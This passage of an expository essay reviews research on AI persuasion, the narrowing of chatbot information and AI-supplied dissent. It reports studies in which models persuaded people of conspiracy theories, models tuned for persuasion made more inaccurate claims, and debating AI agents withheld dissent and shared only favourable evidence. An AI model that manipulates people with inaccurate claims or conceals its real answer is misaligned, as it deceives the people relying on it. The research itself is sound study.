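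Later experiments support the basic finding. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes one with nearly 1,000 people, in which the dialogues worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, applied it to theories about events that were still developing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote all three papers, so their results aren't fully independent confirmation.

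People in these experiments may have changed their minds because the evidence was true or because the AI was good at arguing. The chatbot in the 2024 study had instructions to "very effectively persuade" people, but the Science Media Centre reports that 99% of a fact-checked sample of its arguments were true, which gives some support to the first explanation. The dialogues also persuaded people who thought they were talking to a human, so deference to a machine can't be the whole explanation.

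But the AI always argued against conspiracy theories, and most of the good evidence supports that side. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so an AI's claims evidently don't have to be true to be persuasive.

### Persuasion on political questions

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers chose in advance which side the AI would argue for. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who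 had no such conversation.

Averaged across conditions, the AI moved people 9.4 points towards the position it was defending. It defended a mix of left-wing and right-wing positions, so people were not moving towards one consistent view of politics. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling it to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Differences in the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

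Fact-checking showed that 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The table gives the effects of some of these changes in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
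| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive options. The effect would rise to 15.9 points, and the AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of about six. Nearly 30% of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, so each conversation would contain six to seven inaccurate claims, up from about one.

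The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims. Persuasiveness did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of large amounts of fabrication.

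People in these experiments were responding to information, which is better than responding to flattery or threats. But they couldn't check 20 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and a false claim that sounds like evidence can be as persuasive as a true one. An honest AI that gave its real reasons could bring people closer to the truth in the same way, but the accuracy of their beliefs would then depend much more on the AI's honesty than on their own ability to spot mistakes.

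The loss of accuracy matters even if the AI is right about the main question. Suppose a developer trained an AI to be as persuasive as possible, and it then tried to persuade sceptics that smaller classes raise earnings. A sceptic might accept the true conclusion along with several false beliefs about the studies behind it. This is another reason to have an AI answer questions without campaigning. The experiments don't show that honest answers given on request have the same problem.

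It is unclear how far these effects extend outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI. The 9.4 points also come from an AI that was trying to persuade, so they don't measure the effect of ordinary advice. The 80% acceptance rate for such advice in the class-size example was only an illustration.

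### How varied the answers are

AI could also narrow opinion by giving everyone the same facts, without trying to persuade anyone. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied those facts are. They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, wording the request 200 different ways for each topic. Software then broke the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning, so that the study measured variety in information rather than in wording.

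If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*, the variety score is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

The score can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A chatbot that gives four reasons for smaller classes equally often scores 4. If one reason makes up 85% of its answers and the other three 5% each, it scores 1.8.

Variety has grown over the past three years in three of the four model families tested, but every model was less varied than a simple web search. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored an average of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results, which makes it about 16% less varied than the search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as "18.7 per cent less" varied, but 18.7% is how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5. The true gap could be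 larger, because the method gives only a lower limit for the search results.

Wright and colleagues found that letting a model read web pages before answering raised its score for variety of information by about 70% on average. They warn that this benefit could disappear if AI comes to write most of those pages. They also found that larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate when their later training was the same. As models grow, they may therefore become more accurate but less varied, although the two studies used different tasks.

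Some of the missing information is local. When the topic was tied to one of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia for five of them. The claims did not match the local-language Wikipedia significantly better for any of the eight. So a reader who asks in English about an event abroad may never learn how people there describe it.

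The score counts false claims as well as true ones, so a website full of invented statistics would add to the variety of a search. A high score also doesn't show that dissent is represented, since a model could make 2,600 different claims and still leave out a sceptic's best argument. The score compares what a whole population could come across, whereas one person might open only two pages out of 40 or ask a chatbot only once. The results show that chatbots offer less varied information than the web does, but they don't show that chatbot users think more alike.

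### Models that imitate philosophers

AI can also understate how much people disagree. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven language models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked the models to answer a survey as each philosopher would. The models' answers varied less than those the philosophers had already given themselves. On a scale from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it, the average variance per question was 0.062 for the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models.

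The models relied heavily on stereotypes. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' imitations, the difference averaged 69 points.

The method probably explains part of the lost disagreement, because Shi and Haupt set the models to give their single most likely answer every time. If a model gave each of the 277 philosophers a 70% chance of accepting some view, it would answer "accept" for all of them, even though that probability implies that about 83 would disagree. Letting the models answer with some randomness might restore some of the variety, but Shi and Haupt leave that for future work. The human data also had gaps, because the philosophers had answered only about a fifth of the questions.

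Other studies have found the same pattern. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared physicists and philosophers of science with a model's imitations of them. The average answers were within ten percentage points on about two thirds of the statements, but the imitations' answers were consistently less spread out. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to an opinion survey had only about 24% of the variance of the real ones.

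A chatbot with this weakness could mislead a parent who asks how divided researchers are about class size. It might correctly say that most think smaller classes help, but understate how many are sceptical.

Models also tend to give similar answers when asked for their own views. The philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models a standard survey of philosophical opinion. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, most of them often agreed even where philosophers tend to disagree, for example in favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. If AI advice does make people's moral views converge, they may converge on positions like this one, which no outcome can confirm or refute.

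### What a long-term study would measure

The evidence so far shows convergence in wording and, to a lesser degree, in information. It also shows that a conversation can change a person's beliefs for a month or two, but it doesn't show that a population's beliefs converge over several years. The ChatGPT conversations that Qiu and colleagues studied can't establish whether that happens.

A study that could settle the question would assign whole towns, rather than individuals, to different kinds of AI advice, because people pass on what they hear. Some towns might use one shared chatbot, and others a mixture of models with different training. In a third group, the chatbot could ask for people's own estimates before giving its answer. Towns with no AI would make the best comparison, but they would be hard to find because ChatGPT alone has a billion weekly users, as Conlon and Schwardmann note.

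Researchers would question the same people every few months for several years. They would ask what people believed, how sure they were, and what they had seen for themselves that supported or contradicted their beliefs. Many questions would need answers that became known during the study, as forecasting questions do, so that researchers could find out where the AI had been wrong.

If the AI was right 95% of the time, it would be wrong on about ten of 200 such questions, and those ten would be the most informative. If opinion moved towards the AI's answers as quickly on those ten as on the other 190, people would be relying on its skill or reputation. Slower movement would mean that people's own evidence was partly counteracting the AI's influence.

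The study would also have to measure whether people made the same mistakes. A town where people err independently and a town where everyone copies one AI could have the same average accuracy, so the average alone would not show the difference.

Finally, some people could stop using the AI near the end of the study. Researchers could then ask them to explain what they believed and to answer an objection they hadn't heard. That would test whether they had learned the reasons for their beliefs or only the conclusions, and show how many people in each town could still make a good case against the AI's answer.

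## Whether mistaken dissent improves judgement, and whether an AI can supply it

Dissenters can correct an error when they are right, and improve an estimate when they know something new. In most of the disputes in the running case, though, the sceptics are wrong. Preserving their dissent would be easier to justify if even wrong opinions improved other people's judgement. Psychologists have tested this idea on small groups, and philosophers of science have modelled it in whole research communities.

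If mistaken dissent improves judgement, an AI might be able to provide that benefit itself. It can argue for a view it rates as 5% likely whenever someone asks, so nobody would have to hold a false belief for other people's sake.

### Groups in which nobody starts with the right answer

To find out whether mistaken dissent helps, researchers need groups whose members disagree but are all wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues created such groups with a hiring exercise in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Students read about four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Each candidate had ten traits, all clearly good or clearly bad, but each student saw only six per candidate, selected so that the best candidate, C, looked worse than the others.

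| Candidate | All ten traits | The six each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group's members together know enough to find the best option, but they have to share facts that are each known to only one member.

After each student had picked a favourite candidate, the researchers formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed about the choice. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and asked for a unanimous decision. Other groups received all the information at the start.

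| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one prefers C | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Groups with mistaken dissenters were nearly four times as likely to find the right answer as groups that agreed, though most of them still failed. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

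Videos of the discussions suggest that disagreement helped mainly by making them more thorough. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. One of the groups that agreed stopped once its members found that they had the same favourite. People who disagree have to give reasons, so more facts came up about all the candidates, including C, whom nobody had preferred. Disagreement also made the discussions less one-sided, but this seems to have mattered less.

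The result is fragile, because the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 28 unanimous groups had chosen C. A 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit from conflict. Groups with two opposed factions solved a similar problem 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose members were meant to start in agreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect a flaw in the earlier method, which produced the intended pattern of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups.

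The experiment also covers only groups that began with mostly wrong opinions, whereas the AI in the running case is right 95% of the time. Suppose that people who rely on it would correct 7% of its errors if they all agreed with it, and 26% if some of them disagreed for bad reasons. Over 1,000 questions with 50 errors, the dissent would correct nine or ten more. But if it also led people to reject 1% of the 950 right answers, the gain would disappear. We can't tell from this experiment how often that would happen, because none of the groups that disagreed had a correct majority.

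Dissent may not have been the best remedy for these groups either. They failed because members did not share important facts that only they knew, and the groups that had all the facts chose C every time without any dissent. An AI could ask each member privately for everything they knew and give the whole group the list. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Postmes and colleagues in which a norm of critical discussion improved decisions on hidden profiles.

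### Scientists who persist with the theory that looks worse

In science, the missing evidence often doesn't exist until someone does an experiment. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. Researchers had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria cause them. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, because he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it about 30 years later. Each scientist who gave up had responded sensibly to the best evidence available, but once almost nobody was testing the idea, the mistake was hard to discover.

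Zollman built a model of this kind of failure, which Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe and test. It works as follows:

1. Doctors can use an old treatment that works 50% of the time or a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old treatment's success rate, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse.
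2. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better. She gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better.
3. She updates her credence on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and then chooses again.

Only doctors who use the new treatment produce useful evidence. If they all stop using it, the evidence stops and the community keeps the worse treatment permanently.

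Chance results can easily lead doctors to abandon a better treatment. The new treatment cures 501 patients in 1,000 on average, but by chance it will cure fewer than 500 in about 46% of batches of 1,000. A batch with 485 cures, one standard deviation below the average, would lower a doctor's credence that the new treatment is better from 0.52 to 0.49, and she would go back to the old one. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can make them all switch at once. If each doctor hears from only two others, the bad news spreads slowly, and some may keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it works.

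Doctors with strong initial opinions protect the community in the same way. But Zollman found that combining this stubbornness with poor communication can prevent the doctors from ever agreeing. He concluded that science needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. Limiting communication helped only when learning was hard because the treatments were almost equally good, there were few doctors, or each doctor collected little data. With ten doctors treating 1,000 patients each, the benefit was less than two percentage points if the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared if it worked 52.5% of the time. Large communities gained almost nothing from limiting communication. When 100 doctors all shared their results,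 they found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Limiting each doctor to two contacts raised the success rate to 100% but increased the average to 1,977 rounds.

This finding weakens the case for keeping scientists ignorant of one another's work. It weakens the case for transient diversity much less, since such diversity was valuable in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. They suggest that when learning is hard, researchers should keep testing both theories even if one looks less promising, or demand more data before settling on either.

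In these simulations the new treatment is better. If it were worse, every doctor who persisted with it would give patients worse care. Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that keep scientists' work diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

The community in the model needs data on the unpopular option, and people can collect that data without believing in it. For example, an AI that is 95% confident that smaller classes raise earnings could advise 95 of 100 school districts to reduce class sizes. It could suggest that the other five, picked at random, wait a few years and keep careful records, if they are willing. If it told all 100 to reduce class sizes at once, it would remove the comparison most likely to show that it was wrong.

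### Hearing an argument from someone who believes it

Mill wanted people to hear objections "from persons who actually believe them". But he also wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and supply them with "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood because it was his job. Mill seems to have regarded such a critic as a worthwhile substitute when no believer is available.

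The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of one experiment, in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read messages that supposedly came from the other members of her group, but the researchers had written them all. Two of these members agreed with her that the award should be low. In some groups another member, B, argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

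Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of ways to support their original position, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought more broadly.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that another privately disagreed, but they didn't know what the third thought. Judged by the number and quality of solutions participants came up with, the sincere dissenter was more effective than all three advocates, including the one who believed the position she was assigned to argue.

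In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that meeting someone who truly believes something different stimulates people's thinking, and that they can't argue in the same way with someone who is pretending. She also says that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so one challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to disagree.

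These experiments measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not whether they reached the truth. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that groups make better decisions when they use a devil's advocate, although part of the improvement may come from a more structured debate. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than none, but less stimulating than a sincere one.

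### An AI as devil's advocate

An AI has some advantages in this role. It can find the best published arguments for almost any position, and it has no friendships or job to lose by annoying the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested a language model as a dissenter in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with the help of an AI's recommendation, while the language model challenged either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge better when to rely on it. The experiment didn't compare the language model with a sincere human dissenter.

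Nemeth's results suggest that better arguments alone would not make an AI as effective as a sincere dissenter. B's arguments were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from what participants believed about B. An AI could get the full effect by claiming to believe the minority's view, but it would be lying. If it says it is playing a role, as an honest system must, people may treat its objections as an exercise and look for ways to dismiss them.

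Developers could avoid this by using several AI systems that give different answers. No system would have to pretend, because each would report its own estimate.

### One dissenter on a panel of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to such panels. They asked 348 people in Japan to make yes-or-no predictions about 50 cases each, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right on 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote explanations for their predictions. Before seeing any advice, people were right about 64% of the time.

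On two of the tasks, three AIs improved people's accuracy more than one did. On the income task, for example, people were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Panels of five gave no further benefit.

The effect of dissent is clearest when a participant's first answer differed from that of most of the panel. The table shows how participants with three advisers responded in such cases.

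| Task | Switched when the AI majority was right: panel unanimous / divided | Kept their own answer when it was right: panel unanimous / divided |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When one AI dissented, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority but much worse at accepting a right one. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people's final answers in these cases were right about half the time after a divided panel, slightly less often than after a unanimous one.

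The same pattern appeared in panels of five. On the reoffending task, a single dissenting AI cut the share of people who switched to the majority's answer from 67% to 38%, but their accuracy in these cases also fell, from 67% to 37%. When the panel split three to two, advice didn't reliably improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think a near-even split confused people.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of dissent, because the researchers didn't randomize when the AIs disagreed. The AIs probably disagreed more often on harder cases, which people would have found harder too.

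Relieving the pressure to conform would reduce accuracy more if the AI were much more accurate than its users. In the running case, the AI is right in 285 of its 320 disagreements with a person. If people reacted to this AI as they did to unanimous panels on the income task, they would end up right on about 264 of the 320. If a developer added a scripted dissenter and people reacted as they did to divided panels, they would be right on only about 152. With the dissenter, people would keep about 14 more of their own right answers but miss about 125 that they would otherwise have taken from the AI.

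### How often a good panel looks divided

Even without a scripted dissenter, panels of accurate AIs will often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers take each side. If each of *K* independent advisers is right with probability *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of a visible division is

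1 − *q*^(*K*−1) (*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1) (*Kq* + *p*).

If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel looks divided 61% of the time. A panel of 20 copies of the AI in the running case would look divided 26% of the time if their errors were independent.

As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible division both become nearly certain. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(*pq*) and the chance of near-unanimity by about *p*, where *p* is each adviser's chance of being right and *q* is 1 − *p*. These factors are equal when *p* is 0.8. Above that level, a correct majority approaches certainty faster than a visible division does. Below it, a large enough panel will look divided more often than its majority is right. If *p* is 0.7, this first happens with 14 advisers.

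A split among advisers doesn't show that the question is wide open. If the advisers are independent and each is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/*q*)^*m*, where *m* is the majority's lead in votes. A three-to-two split among five AIs that are each right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, the same as one of these AIs alone. A four-to-one split gives odds of almost 7,000 to 1. People might trust the panel less than a single AI after seeing either split, so a developer would do better to report the probability that the majority is right along with the objections.

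Three AIs with 95% accuracy would all be wrong about once in 8,000 questions if their errors were independent. If each made 50 errors in 1,000 questions and all three shared 40 of them, they would all be wrong at least 40 times. They would also agree more often, so people would see less dissent on the questions where they needed it. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a real panel splits with how often an independent one would. If the real panel splits less often, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, that is evidence that its members' errors have common causes.

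### AI agents that withhold dissent

AIs can also discuss a question among themselves before they give people an answer. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when discussion works better than counting the AIs' initial votes. They compared the answer each AI gave the group with the answer it gave when told nobody would see it.

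In their model, an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's does one of two things. With probability *c* it withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer, which then becomes its private answer too with probability *a*. Otherwise it states its own answer, and agents who meet dissent may reconsider. The net correction rate, *γ*, measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than away from it. A small minority of agents with the right answer changes in size each round by a factor of

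1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if *c* is below a critical value, *γ* / (*γ* + *a*), and dies out if *c* is above it. If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% a round when agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% a round when they withhold it 80% of the time.

Tests with nine language models mostly fitted the theoretical model. On hidden profiles like the one about the pilots, groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of withholding dissent exceeded the critical value. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Forcing agents always to withhold dissent removed nearly all the benefit of discussion, but forcing them never to withhold it helped only one of four language models.

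Speaking up was therefore not enough. Models that reasoned before answering often voiced their dissent, but their private answers also shifted more readily to the majority's, and turning the reasoning off made discussion more useful. These models also tended to share evidence for their own answers and withhold evidence against them, much as the students repeated facts that favoured their own candidates. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, reconsidering led agents away from the right answer more often than towards it, so in the model no amount of open dissent would have helped.

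In this model, the minority that corrects the group has the right answer. Mansuri and colleagues give no reason to add agents that argue for a wrong answer, but good reason to let agents keep an answer that differs from the group's and to make them share contrary evidence. A developer could do both without involving human sceptics. In these experiments, though, the researchers had given the agents all the evidence the group needed.

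### What a simulated dissenter lacks

An AI can replace human dissenters most fully as a source of objections. It can put the sceptics' case to a school board that has never met a sceptic and answer follow-up questions for as long as the board likes. This would provide much of the substitute for controversy that Mill wanted from teachers. Nemeth's work suggests that the board would think harder if it met a real sceptic, but nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to justify keeping people in error.

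An independent sceptic's disagreement provides new evidence about whether a claim is true, even if the sceptic is less accurate than the AI. When an AI with a credence of 0.95 in the claim argues the other side, it has normally taken those arguments into account already, so a listener who trusts the figure has no reason to lower it. Repeating the exercise adds no evidence unless the AI finds something new.

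An AI may be unable to find anything new in the records it has. A teacher who knows that her school recorded the wrong class sizes could correct the error, but someone has to ask her or give her a reason to come forward.

People who believe a view will often go to much more trouble to find such evidence than someone playing devil's advocate would. After other scientists dismissed his work on ulcers, Marshall drank a solution containing the bacteria, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, although no journal would publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

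Such persistence can come from incentives as well as from belief. The programs that exposed KataGo's weakness at Go had no opinion about it, and they succeeded because their developers had trained them to win. Where people can check the answer, AI systems rewarded for finding errors may search harder than any human sceptic. On class size, the search would mean visiting schools, comparing registers with classrooms and following pupils for decades. A government could pay people or use AI systems to do much of this work, whatever they believed. They would still depend on teachers to tell them what is missing from the records, and a teacher who doubts the official answer has more reason to speak up than one who has accepted it.
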